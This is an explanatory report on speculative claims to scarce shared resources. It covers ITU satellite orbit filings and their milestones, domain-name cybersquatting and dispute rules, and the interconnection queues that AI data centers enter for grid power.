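The geostationary ring is about 265,000 kilometres long, so it has plenty of physical room. Interference limits how many satellites it can hold, as it limits radio stations on land. A dish can't separate the signals of two satellites that use the same frequencies and appear too close together in the sky. If satellites have to be two degrees apart, or nearly 1,500 kilometres, the ring has 180 positions for each set of frequencies. Satellites that serve different regions can sometimes sit closer together. But a satellite over the middle of the Pacific can't serve Europe, so the positions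 in view of large, rich markets are the scarcest.

A company can claim an orbital position only through its government, which files on its behalf. ITU's *Non-geostationary satellite systems* lists the filing stages for satellite networks generally. The government first gives notice of the planned orbit and frequencies, which is called advance publication. During coordination, it works with the governments behind other systems to resolve possible interference. It then notifies the ITU of the final details, and the ITU records them in the Master International Frequency Register.

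The claimant also has to bring the frequencies into use within seven years. According to the FCC, that period starts when the ITU receives the advance notice or the request for coordination. A government can therefore hold a place in the queue for years before anyone builds a satellite, and later claimants have to negotiate with it in the meantime.

This priority doesn't confer ownership, since the Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating space. Falle, Wright and colleagues explain in *One million (paper) satellites* (2023) that some types of filing are first come, first served, while others leave operators to coordinate among themselves. The ITU has no enforcement powers, so it relies on national regulators to make companies comply.

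### Equatorial states, reserved positions and Tonga

In the 1970s only a few countries could put a satellite into the geostationary ring, and others feared that the best positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite. In December 1976 Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other countries on the equator responded with the Bogotá Declaration. They argued that the ring exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it was a natural resource of the countries beneath it and not part of outer space. Under the declaration, anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above their territory would need their permission.

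Other governments rejected the claim, and operators kept launching satellites without asking the equatorial states for permission. The argument from gravity would apply to every satellite, including the Moon, because gravity holds them all in orbit. The equatorial states also had no way to keep anyone out. But many developing countries supported their complaint about the treatment of latecomers, and the ITU acted on it in the next decade.

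Two conferences, in 1985 and 1988, drew up a plan that reserved at least one orbital position for every member country, with enough frequencies for a national service. A country doesn't have to hurry to keep its allotment, so the plan ended the race for these positions, but a position can stay empty for decades if its country never buys a satellite. The plan covered only certain frequencies, and the rest stayed open to whoever filed first.

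Between 1988 and 1990, Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with no satellites, filed for 16 orbital positions through a company called Tongasat. After other operators objected, it settled for six. Tongasat began leasing its positions to foreign satellite companies. Falle and colleagues cite it as an early example of filing for more positions than the claimant meant to use.

Whether Tonga abused the system depends on what one thinks the system is for. Tonga held positions it could not fill, like a speculator in homestead land. But it was also a small country earning income from a resource that otherwise went to countries with rockets, and the lessees had a use for the positions.

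### Why people file for more than they can launch

To file, a claimant needs a description of orbits and frequencies, engineering work and a willing government, but not a rocket. Suppose that filing costs $500,000 and that priority would be worth $200 million if the market develops. The claimant breaks even if the chance of that is only 1 in 400. After filing, it can wait, drop the plan at little cost, or use its place in the queue to attract investors. Those who file later bear part of the burden, because they have to negotiate with the claimant over a system that may never exist.

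The industry calls the result "paper satellites". In the earlier land example, letting people claim a plot with little effort or money saved value because the claim settled who owned it. But satellite filings take so little effort or money that hundreds of claimants make them, and each filing leaves everyone else uncertain about which satellites will fly.

ITU members have tried three remedies. In 1997 they began requiring governments to name the planned spacecraft manufacturer and launch provider, which is hard to do without a real project. But the rule doesn't cover all frequency bands. The same year, the ITU's council introduced fees to recover the cost of handling filings. Falle and colleagues report that these fees eventually helped curb speculative geostationary claims, but that member states rejected fees designed to discourage over-filing. The third remedy is the deadline, whose original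 seven-year version had an obvious weakness in low orbits.

### The 2019 milestones

Low Earth orbit extends from a few hundred kilometres above the ground to about 2,000. Satellites there can relay signals with less delay than geostationary ones because they are closer to the ground. They also move across the sky, so an operator needs a large group of them, called a constellation, to provide continuous service. Operators usually arrange a constellation in shells, each a set of orbits at about the same altitude.

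Zhang (2022) explains in *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* that one satellite in one of the planned orbits was enough to bring a whole constellation into use. So one launch within seven years could preserve a claim for thousands of satellites. By 2019, the ITU had spent eight years receiving filings for constellations of hundreds to thousands of satellites.

Governments agreed that operators needed more than seven years to finish a large constellation, but not on how much more. India argued that the extra time should not be so long that claimants could use it to warehouse frequencies, which means holding them unused. The compromise, in ITU's *Resolution 35 (WRC-19)* (2019), keeps the one-satellite test and adds three deadlines:

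| Years after filing | Satellites required | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | One | The claim lapses |
| 9 | 10% of the total | Total cut to at most 10 times the number deployed |
| 12 | 50% of the total | Total cut to at most twice the number deployed |
| 14 | 100% of the total | Total cut to the number deployed |

The cuts remove unused claims without penalizing companies for making them. Suppose two companies each intend to launch 300 satellites. One files for 300 and the other for 10,000, and both have 30 in orbit after nine years. The first has met its 10 percent target. The second has missed its target of 1,000, so its total is cut to ten times the number it has in orbit, or 300. Both now need 150 satellites by year 12. The second company also keeps its original date in the register, provided that it only removes satellites and orbits and makes minor adjustments to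 the rest, and that the changes cause no additional interference. Under the milestone rules, it is no worse off for having asked for 33 times as many satellites, and for nine years it had the option of a much larger system.

The milestones also apply only to listed frequencies between 10.7 and 51.4 gigahertz. De Selding's *E-Space registers 116,640-satellite C-band network with ITU through France* reports that the start-up E-Space later filed through France for 116,640 satellites that would use only C-band. C-band lies between about 4 and 8 gigahertz, below every frequency on the 2019 list, so under that resolution one satellite would be enough.

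Where the milestones apply, operators can meet them with almost no margin. Norway had notified STEAM-2B as a constellation of 1,584 satellites, which needed 158 to pass the first milestone. Norway reported 159 in a register entry that the ITU received in December 2025.

Falle and colleagues judge that the milestones have done little to deter speculation, since governments filed for more than 900,000 satellites between the rule's adoption and the end of 2022. That total doesn't show how many they would have filed for without the rule, and satellites and launches were becoming cheaper over the same period. But the calculation above also gives a reason to expect little deterrence. The deadlines remove paper claims from the register only after nine years or more, and until then a larger filing is no riskier than a small one.

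### A million satellites on paper

Falle and colleagues searched the ITU's database of filings "as received" for every constellation of ten or more satellites filed from 2017 to 2022. They found more than 300 constellations with over a million satellites in total, more than 115 times the number then operating. Eight of the constellations had over 10,000 satellites each. China had filed for about 65 constellations and the United States for about 45, but some of the very large ones came from countries with small space programmes, such as Rwanda and Solomon Islands.

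Rwanda's filing of autumn 2021 was the largest. Its space agency announced 327,320 satellites in two constellations, Cinnamon-217 and Cinnamon-937. Falle and colleagues give 337,320 for Cinnamon-937 alone, and the higher figure seems to be right. According to SpaceWatch.Global (2021), Cinnamon-217 is a subset of Cinnamon-937, so it adds nothing to the total. Advanced Television's *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites* (2023) describes one shell above the equator and 26 others with 12,970 satellites each. Those 26 shells contain 337,220 satellites, which leaves 100 of the 337,320 for the equatorial shell.

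The heads of the African Union's and South Africa's space agencies told Space Intel Report that the filing had surprised them too. Francis Ngabo, who ran the Rwandan agency, said in The New Times that its purpose was to secure "the possibility of future satellite launches", in line with Rwanda's ambition to become a hub for the African space industry. Media reports linked the filing to E-Space, founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. E-Space had launched three demonstration satellites by mid-2023. It said it remained committed to the Rwandan filing even after it filed through France.

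A company can choose which government to file through, and governments differ in their fees and how closely they examine a plan. Falle and colleagues compare this with shipping, where owners register vessels in countries with lax rules. They don't accuse Rwanda of bad faith, and they note that the ITU's open procedure gives smaller countries a way into the industry.

The count has kept growing. *SNIFFLES I* (2026), a paper on satellite interference with radio telescopes, gives 1.8 million satellites by November 2025, based on informal communication from the ITU's filing branch. Canales's *1.7 Million Satellites* (2026) gives a similar total, but it counts proposals by major companies, including a million data-center satellites that SpaceX requested from the US regulator in January 2026, after the date of the ITU figure. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

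These totals are not forecasts. *A Dynamical Systems Analysis of the Effects of the Launch Rate Distribution* (2022) used the same database to estimate future launches. Its researchers first removed duplicate filings by the same organization, and they noted that the ITU had not yet reviewed the entries. SpaceX split one constellation into about 22 filings, and three governments filed for OneWeb. Falle and colleagues tried to exclude such repeats, but any they missed would make their count too high.

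### Are the Chinese filings warehousing?

In December 2025 China filed for more than 200,000 satellites, in two constellations of 96,714 each, CTC-1 and CTC-2, and a dozen smaller ones. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) cites a report that China is exploiting loopholes in the ITU's rules. On this reading, the filings put China ahead of later claimants for orbits and frequencies it can't yet use. By June 2026 China had launched only about 200 satellites for Qianfan, its rival to SpaceX's Starlink internet network.

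China Daily's *Multiple satellite filings demonstrate transparency, responsibility and ambition* (2026) calls the filings routine. The editorial says the rules reward early filing, that other countries had already applied for constellations of more than 100,000 satellites, and that claimants lose their frequencies if they miss the milestones. It cites Chinese factories able to build 1,000 satellites a year as proof of "commitment rather than speculation".

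The editorial makes the deadlines sound stricter than they are, because it lists two, five and seven years without mentioning the seven years that come first. China has until late 2032 to launch one satellite for each constellation and until late 2039 to complete them. To launch all 193,428 satellites of CTC-1 and CTC-2 by then, it would need to average about 13,800 a year, or the output of 14 such factories from the start. The first 10 percent, about 19,300 satellites, is due by late 2034. Three such factories could build that many, but China would also need the rockets to launch them. Hu Haiying, who runs Qianfan, has confirmed that launch capacity is a worry.

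The two readings can both be true. China may have followed the rules exactly and still have asked for far more than it expects to launch, because the rules allow this and its rivals do the same. Hu describes orbits and frequencies as "non-renewable" and being taken quickly, which is how someone in a race would reason. "Non-renewable" isn't literally true, since a shell empties when its satellites come down. But an operator can keep its place by replacing its satellites, so the effect on a latecomer may be similar.

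### SpaceX and the orbital data centers

American companies also need a licence from the FCC, which sets its own deadlines. In 2020 SpaceX applied to launch nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites. In January 2026 the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) allowed 7,500 more, for a total of 15,000. The FCC put off a decision on the remaining 14,988, which SatNews (2026) describes as meant for orbits above 600 kilometres. SpaceX has to launch half of the 15,000 by December 2028 and the rest by December 2031. In July 2026 the company asked to launch another 100,000 satellites for a third generation, as Jewett (2026) reports in *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*.

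SpaceX filed the largest request on January 30, 2026, for up to a million solar-powered satellites that would work as data centers to meet demand for AI computing. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company asked to be exempted from the usual deployment deadlines and from posting a surety bond, which an operator can forfeit if it fails to build. With both exemptions, the licence would have been little more than a paper claim, because SpaceX would have had no deadline to build and no money at stake.

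The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on November 25, 2026. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) gives the deadlines as one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent by 2035, half by 2038 and all by 2040. These match the ITU's intervals of seven, nine, twelve and fourteen years, but the penalty is harsher because SpaceX would lose the authorization if it missed a milestone. According to *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (IBTimes UK, 2026), SpaceX must also submit a final plan for limiting debris and apply again before it launches anything above 600 kilometres.

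Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, called the proposal a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The schedule partly supports that view. Between November 2038 and November 2040, SpaceX would have to launch up to 500,000 satellites, or about 685 a day. At that rate, it would launch the equivalent of Starlink's current fleet every 16 days. That fleet has just over 11,000 satellites and has grown by about 2,000 a year since mid-2023. SpaceX expects its new Starship rocket to lower launch costs, and it told investors that it could begin deploying the data centers as early as 2028.

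Regulators may not fully enforce their deadlines. Amazon's licence required it to have half of its 3,232 satellites in orbit by July 30, 2026. The FCC waived the deadline but imposed a 20-month spectrum penalty, according to Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026). A regulator has good reason to be lenient with a company that has already spent heavily on satellites, since cancelling the licence would waste them. But if claimants expect leniency, a strict deadline does less to discourage large requests.

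The data-center plan also differs from the older rushes because it claims the orbit itself. The satellites would communicate mainly by laser, and SpaceX asked to use radio frequencies only on an unprotected basis, meaning it must not interfere with other users and can't demand protection from them. Some satellites would follow the line between day and night, where sunlight is almost constant, and other companies want those orbits too. Smith counts nine companies with such plans. Five are American, and only SpaceX has approval.

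No register gives anyone priority over the physical space in these orbits. If SpaceX fills them first, it will in effect hold a claim to them, because others will have to fit around its satellites or accept a higher risk of collision. The FCC found SpaceX's debris plan acceptable below 600 kilometres but treated harm to astronomy and the environment as outside its jurisdiction.

### What only launches can reveal

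A filing shows that someone thinks a particular orbit and set of frequencies might become valuable and is willing to pay a small sum to be early. The timing of filings can also reveal rivalry. In 2015 OneWeb, SpaceX, Thales Alenia Space, Telesat and KleoConnect all made large filings within months of one another, which is good evidence that they were racing for a place in the queue, whatever each meant to build.

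The number of satellites in a filing is much weaker evidence of intent. *A Report to ESO Council on the Impact of Satellite Constellations* (2021), submitted to the European Southern Observatory's council, describes some ITU filings as "aspirational or strategic". An honest but optimistic operator can submit the same documents as a speculator. A contract with a satellite manufacturer or a launch company is stronger evidence because it costs more, which is why the 1997 rule required information about both. Launches are the best evidence, because each one costs far more than the paperwork.

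Even a launch may be a token gesture, because a single satellite meets the ITU's seven-year deadline for a constellation of any size. The milestone for having 10 percent of a constellation in orbit will be a better test. To meet it, China needs 9,671 satellites in each of its two large constellations by late 2034, and SpaceX needs 100,000 data centers in orbit by November 2035. If Rwanda's frequencies are on the 2019 list, it would need more than 33,000 satellites in orbit by autumn 2030 to keep its whole claim.

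Governments could change the rules before then. Wright and Falle, in *One million paper satellites*, suggest higher fees for larger filings or limits on the number of satellites, and think the ITU could adopt them in 2027 or 2031. Falle and colleagues also suggest a bond that the operator gets back once its satellites have left orbit. A fee per satellite would correct the weakness in the milestones, because the company that wants 300 satellites would have to pay for the other 9,700 it files for. A limit would also need a rule for who gets the places under it. If governments gave those places to existing claimants, as they did with fishing quotas, the prospect of a limit would be another reason to file now.

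## Domain names: registration and dispute records

Unlike a company that files for satellites, which must eventually launch one, someone who registers an internet domain name never has to build anything. They can keep the name indefinitely by renewing it, often for ten or twenty dollars a year.

The part of a domain name after the last dot, such as .com or .org, is its top-level domain. For each top-level domain, a registry keeps the master list of names, and registrars sell those names to the public. If nobody holds a name, the first person to request it and pay gets it. Every name must be unique so that computers can find one another, according to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN, 2026), a nonprofit that has coordinated the system since 1998.

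Trademarks don't have to be unique. Delta Air Lines and Delta Faucet can both use the word "Delta" because people don't confuse airlines with faucets, but only one of them can have delta.com. Registrars don't check whether a buyer has any connection with the name.

### Selling Panavision its own name

In 1995 Dennis Toeppen registered panavision.com, using the name of a well-known maker of film cameras. According to IT Law Wiki's *Panavision v. Toeppen*, his site showed an aerial view of Pana, Illinois. When the company asked for the domain, he demanded $13,000.

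Toeppen had registered names matching more than a hundred other trademarks, including those of Lufthansa and Eddie Bauer. A .com registration then cost $100, so one sale at $13,000 would have paid for 130 names. People came to call this cybersquatting, which means registering a name to profit from someone else's trademark.

Panavision was the first to use the name in business, which is how a company acquires a trademark in the United States, while Toeppen was the first to register it as an internet address. In *Panavision Int'l. L.P. v. Toeppen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Panavision. It held that Toeppen's attempt to sell the domain names was a commercial use that diluted, or weakened, the company's famous trademarks.

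Schwimmer Legal's *Panavision Int'l, L.P. v. Toeppen* (2022) describes the ruling as a stop-gap, because no federal law dealt directly with cybersquatting. It reports the trademark scholar McCarthy's objection that dilution law covers uses that weaken a mark, whereas Toeppen had kept Panavision from using a web address and demanded money for it. Dilution law also protects only famous marks, and Schwimmer Legal questions some of the courts' decisions about which marks were famous.

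### The two remedies of 1999

Congress passed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act in November 1999. It lets a trademark owner sue anyone who registers, sells or uses a confusingly similar domain name with "a bad faith intent to profit" from the mark, which doesn't have to be famous. The court can transfer the name and award the owner between $1,000 and $100,000 per name. If the owners of a hundred trademarks sued and won these damages, a squatter like Toeppen would owe at least $100,000, ten times what he had paid to register the names. An owner who can't find the registrant can sue the domain name itself.

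ICANN approved its Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, or UDRP, the same autumn. Everyone who buys a name under .com or another general top-level domain accepts the policy as part of the contract, so it works across borders. A trademark owner has to prove three things:

- The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the owner's trademark.
- The registrant has no right to the name or legitimate interest in it.
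- The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Toeppen would probably have failed all three parts. Under the policy, offering to sell a name to the trademark owner for more than it cost to register is an example of bad faith. A Mr. Ford who uses his surname for a family website could pass the second part, even though the name matches a car maker's.

The parties argue in writing before one or three panelists, and a case usually takes about two months. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, handles the most cases and charges $1,500 for a single panelist to hear a complaint about up to five names. The panel can transfer or cancel a name but can't award money. A registrant who loses has ten business days to block the transfer by starting a court case.

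### What the case numbers leave out

WIPO received a record 6,282 domain name cases in 2025, compared with 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). These figures include cases under the UDRP and similar policies for country domains. But GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that total decisions by the five organizations that hear UDRP cases fell very slightly that year. The four organizations other than WIPO issued about 44 percent of those decisions.

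Panels order a transfer in more than nine out of ten of the cases they decide. That rate is weak evidence about domain names in general. More than 300 million names exist, and in 2025 WIPO received at most about one case for every 50,000 of them. Trademark owners chose which cases to file, presumably ones they expected to win.

Dispute records also leave out the cybersquatting that owners tolerate or pay for. If a squatter asks for $1,000, the owner saves money by paying, because a complaint costs $1,500 before any legal fees. The complaint process therefore makes it hard to demand $13,000 but does little to prevent small demands. Many companies also register likely variants of their own names to keep others from taking them. These registrations, a kind of paper claim, don't appear in the dispute records either.

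### Do trademark owners get too much protection?

Critics argue that the UDRP favours trademark owners because the owner chooses which organization hears the case. An organization that wants more business has a reason to please owners. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist examined early decisions and found that owners won about 83 percent of cases before one panelist and 60 percent before three. The organization normally picks a single panelist, while both sides have a say in choosing a panel of three.

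Defenders of the policy reply that many registrants never answer the complaint, usually because they have no defence. These cases mostly go to one panelist, while a registrant who pays for a larger panel probably has a good argument. This difference could explain much of the gap Geist found. Biased panels and well-chosen complaints would both produce a high win rate, so finding the cause would require rereading a random sample of decisions, including those in undefended cases.

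Panels can also declare that a complainant has abused the policy to take a name from a legitimate holder, which lawyers call reverse domain name hijacking. Isenberg (2025), in *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest*, reports such findings in 1.3 percent of that quarter's decisions and calls these cases "incredibly uncommon". In one case, the complainant had tried and failed to buy the name, and the registrant could hardly have been targeting the complainant. The 1.3 percent figure is better read as a minimum, because a finding of abuse carries no fine and registrants who don't respond to a complaint don't request such a finding.

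The case for the policy is strongest for invented words such as Panavision, where the name has little value apart from the company's reputation. It is weaker for surnames and ordinary words, because many people could use them honestly. The policy also covers only part of trademark law. WIPO's notable cases of 2025 include a complaint by an influencer with more than 11 million TikTok followers, in which the panel had to consider the difference between cybersquatting and ordinary trademark infringement.

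### Opening a new top-level domain in stages

When a registry opens a new top-level domain, it can deal with some of these conflicts before general sales begin. It usually opens the domain in three stages.

The first stage is the sunrise period, which lasts at least 30 days. Owners who have recorded their marks in the Trademark Clearinghouse, a central database, can buy matching names before anyone else. This favours people who already hold a claim in another register. It also gives the owner of a trademark in an ordinary word an early chance to buy that word under every new domain, even those unrelated to its business.

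An optional paid period follows, which favours buyers who value a name highly and have the money. The registry may auction contested names or set a high price that falls each day. If the price starts at $10,000 and drops by $1,000 a day, someone willing to pay $8,000 can buy the name after two days. Waiting longer would lower the price further but risks losing the name to another buyer.

General registration then begins at ordinary prices, first come, first served. This favours the fastest buyers, including those who use software to submit requests the moment sales open. For at least the first 90 days, anyone who tries to register a name matching a recorded trademark receives a warning, though they can still buy the name.

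These protections don't remove the cost to trademark owners. A company that paid $50 a year to hold its name under each of a thousand top-level domains would spend $50,000 a year on addresses it might never use.

### The application rounds of 2012 and 2026

ICANN also takes applications for the right to run new top-level domains. It accepts them during a fixed period, and the order in which they arrive doesn't matter. For the 2026 round, Mellet (2026) told trademark owners in *New gTLDs* that an application on August 11 would count the same as one on May 2. Most applicants waited until the final days, which is evidence that people stop hurrying when being early brings no advantage.

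In 2012, ICANN nearly brought back a race to decide the order in which it would process the applications. It planned a contest known as "digital archery", in which applicants would try to send an online message as close as possible to a chosen time. After complaints, it held a random draw instead.

Most of the figures below come from CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026). A contention set is a group of applications that can't all succeed because the names are identical or too similar.

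| | 2012 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fee | $185,000 | $227,000 |
| Applications | 1,930 | 1,610 |
| Contention sets | 234 | 226 |
| Change to a second-choice name | No | Yes |
| Private auctions between applicants | Yes | No |
| New top-level domains in operation | 1,241 by June 2026 | None by November 2026 |

ICANN auctioned some contested names from the 2012 round. Google paid about $25 million for .app in 2015, as BTC-ECHO's *OpenAI gegen Google und Meta* (2026) recounts, and .web sold for $135 million the next year. Applicants also settled many contests in private auctions and often kept the prices secret, so the known prices are an incomplete sample.

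In a typical private auction, the losers shared the winner's payment. If six companies wanted a name and the winner paid $5 million, each of the other five received $1 million, more than five times the application fee. An applicant could profit from applying for a popular name and losing. National Law Review's *ICANN Announces Reveal Day and Key Deadlines for 2026 New gTLD Round* (2026) explains that competing applicants in the 2026 round may not discuss a settlement until the contest is over. ICANN will auction any names still in dispute and, according to Domain Incite, keep the proceeds. Someone who applied only to be paid for losing would now lose money, since even an applicant who withdrew by November 27 for a 65 percent refund gave up $79,450 of the basic fee.

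The second-choice option reduced the number of applications in contention from 885 to 709, or from 54 to 44 percent of the total. Applicants had two weeks in October to switch to a replacement name they had included in their application, provided nobody else had asked for it. They did so for 152 of the 287 eligible applications. The 2012 round had no such option, so the similar numbers of contention sets in the table don't show whether the ban on private auctions discouraged speculation.

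A fixed application period removes the advantage of applying quickly, but applicants with more money still have an advantage. North American and European applicants filed 1,368 of the 1,610 applications, while those from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean filed 27. ICANN offered qualifying applicants a 75 to 85 percent discount on the fee, and applicants in the discount program filed 50 applications.

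The most popular choice in October was .agent, a common term for AI software that carries out tasks by itself. Its 13 applicants, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, would together have paid nearly $3 million in basic fees for a name only one of them can have. TechRadar's *Could .chatgpt and .claude be the next generation of web domains?* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied for 15 names, including .agi, which six others also wanted. Anthropic applied only for .anthropic and .claude.

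### Anguilla's .ai

Countries and many territories have their own two-letter top-level domains. Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 15,000 people, has .ai because its country code is AI. UWI Five Islands' *Anguilla strikes digital gold* reports that for nearly three decades, income from the domain rarely exceeded 5 percent of government revenue. Companies began rushing to register .ai names after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

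There were 598,007 .ai names at the start of January 2025 and more than a million a year later, according to Domain Name Wire's *ai namespace hits 1 million domain names* (2026). Anguilla received EC$86.8 million from the domain in 2023 and EC$104.3 million in 2024, according to Anguilla Focus' *ai on track to exceed one million registered domains by early 2026* (2025). In 2025 it received about EC$230 million (about US$85 million, or roughly $5,700 per resident), according to Anguilla Focus' *ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025* (2026). The government had projected EC$132 million.

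The premier said that income from the .ai domain had reached US$90 million in August 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nagy csapás érte a „.ai” domainnevet tulajdonló szigetet?* (2026). This must be the total for the year so far, because February set a monthly record of EC$32.8 million, or about US$12 million.

Anguilla got .ai without competing for it, but its customers compete for the names under it. Domain Name Wire estimates that registrars pay $140 for the required first two years, of which the company managing the domain takes 10 percent. If a short, memorable name is worth far more than that, the first person to register it keeps the difference. Anguilla's income also depends on renewals, so it could fall quickly if companies lost interest in .ai.

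A new name for AI set off another rush in September 2026, for domains ending in .si, Slovenia's top-level domain. President Trump told the United Nations that the US government would start calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, and a week later he signed an order to that effect. TechRadar's *Scalpers from the US are not the only players* (2026) reports that new .si registrations rose from 3,515 in August to 46,066 in September. On October 9 the registry's website showed 19,541 new registrations in the previous 24 hours.

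Many of the buyers seem to have wanted to resell the names. The security company Netcraft looked at .si names registered through one registrar between Trump's poll of his followers about the new term and the UN speech. The holders had quickly put just over half of these names up for sale. Netcraft also found 87 .com names that combined well-known brands with "superintelligence". Someone had registered them hours before Trump signed the order and was asking $20,000 for each, much as Toeppen had done with panavision.com.

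Demand for .ai names has not clearly fallen. Anguilla's technology minister said it rose in September, and CircleID's *si Registrations Overtake .ai as AI-Related Domain Demand Shifts* reports rising resale prices for both domains in the third quarter. Buyers can register a .si name for a single year, so many speculators will have to decide in autumn 2027 whether to renew.

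## Power for AI data centers: what the connection queues show

The AI boom that enriched Anguilla has also set off a race for electricity. A big data center can draw as much power as a city and can't open without it, so developers often ask for a grid connection long before they build. By August 2026, data centers and other large users had asked to take 474 gigawatts (GW) from the main Texas grid. That grid had never delivered more than 91 GW at once, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

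### A place in line

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that grid operators put every proposed power plant through a series of studies before anyone can build it. The studies establish what new lines or equipment the grid would need and who must pay for them. The list of plants in this process is called an interconnection queue. Large users such as data centers file similar requests to connect, usually through the local utility, which checks whether the grid can carry the extra load.

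Operators traditionally studied requests one at a time, in order of arrival. If a line had room for 300 megawatts (MW) and two developers each wanted 200, the first to apply could use the existing line, while the second had to wait or pay for a new one. An early place in the queue was therefore a claim on spare capacity, and it became more valuable as that capacity ran out.

The US queue for power plants and batteries peaked at about 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, more than twice the country's existing generating capacity, according to PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023*. It has since shrunk. The laboratory found that developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. In 2026 the data firm Interconnection.fyi counted 1,980 GW across 9,018 active projects.

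Most of this capacity will probably never operate. KnowledgeLib's *US Interconnection Queue Status (2026)*, a summary of the laboratory's figures, reports that about 13 percent of the capacity that entered the queue between 2000 and 2019 reached commercial operation, while developers withdrew 77 percent. The typical wait from request to operation grew from under two years for plants built in 2000–2007 to more than four years.

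### Several requests for one project

Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers* explains that data center developers commonly file for several locations and then choose one, partly based on how soon and how cheaply each can connect. A developer who needs 500 MW and files for that amount in five places adds 2,500 MW to the queues. The developer may have an honest reason for this, since it may not learn which utility can connect it first until the studies are done. Two developers competing for the same AI company as a tenant may also both file, although only one will build.

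These extra requests are paper claims, and they delay everyone else. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT, 2026), which runs the state's main grid, found that each new large project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which it then had to repeat. According to Henry's *Large Load Update*, requests from users of more than 75 MW nearly tripled in the 11 months to October 2025, from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW. They then more than doubled again by August 2026.

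### From first come to first ready

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) changed the rules for connecting generators to the grid in July 2023 with Order 2023. Grid operators now study projects in groups and give priority to those that are ready to build (Clean Power Press, 2025). A developer has to show that it controls the land and put down deposits that grow as the studies advance, and it may owe a penalty if it withdraws late.

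Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) credits the order with getting weak projects to leave sooner. The laboratory is more cautious, saying that the reforms and market conditions may both have contributed to the 2025 withdrawals. Its caution seems right, because Congress cut tax credits for wind and solar power that year. A general readiness rule alone doesn't explain why gas projects in the queue grew by 1.85 GW in one recent period while solar projects fell by 3.73 GW.

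Britain's 2025 reform added a second test. A generator must show that it is ready, for example with land rights or planning permission, and also that it fits the government's plan for how much of each technology the country needs. A battery project with land and permits can lose its place in the queue because the plan already has enough batteries. The British system therefore allocates connections partly by administrative choice.

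For large users, federal reform is at an earlier stage. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for new customers of 50 MW or more. The National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026) lists speculative and duplicate requests among FERC's concerns. According to Mondaq's *FERC Directs New York Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff* (2026), the order to New York's operator calls for a standard agreement that makes large users bear the costs and risks of the grid upgrades they need. The orders set no national deposit and don't apply to ERCOT, whose grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

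Several grid operators filed proposals with FERC on November 16. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, proposed studying large users and generators together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). In October, FERC had rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have cut power to large users without matching new generation. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

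### Texas: a new law, a first batch and a pause

Texas acted earlier with Senate Bill 6 of 2025, which covers users of 75 MW or more. According to McGuireWoods, a law firm, these users have to pay at least $100,000 for a first study and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. They also have to prove that they control the site, make a financial commitment and accept cuts to their supply in an emergency.

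ERCOT then replaced one-by-one studies with a group study called Batch Zero. To enter it, most large users had to put up security of $50,000 per MW by July 24, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $25 million for a 500 MW project. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that in September ERCOT provisionally admitted 362 projects with requests totaling 191.8 GW and excluded 373 with requests totaling more than 300 GW. Together, these requests exceed August's 474 GW, and ERCOT warned that the numbers would change.

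The state's Public Utility Commission softened its draft of the permanent rules before adopting them on September 18. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) reports that the commission dropped a proposed nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per MW and set a flat study charge of $100,000. A customer can now fall up to two years behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. The utility then deducts what it is owed from the customer's security and returns the rest.

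The change matters most to a developer holding places for the same project at several sites. With five places of 500 MW each, it could have lost $125 million in fees under the draft. Now it risks mainly the $100,000 charge at each site and the interest on its security. Under the draft, a developer that withdrew a project would also have lost 80 percent of the security left after costs, which might have led it to keep a failing project in the queue. Generous refunds weaken that reason to stay, but they also make it cheaper to join without a firm plan.

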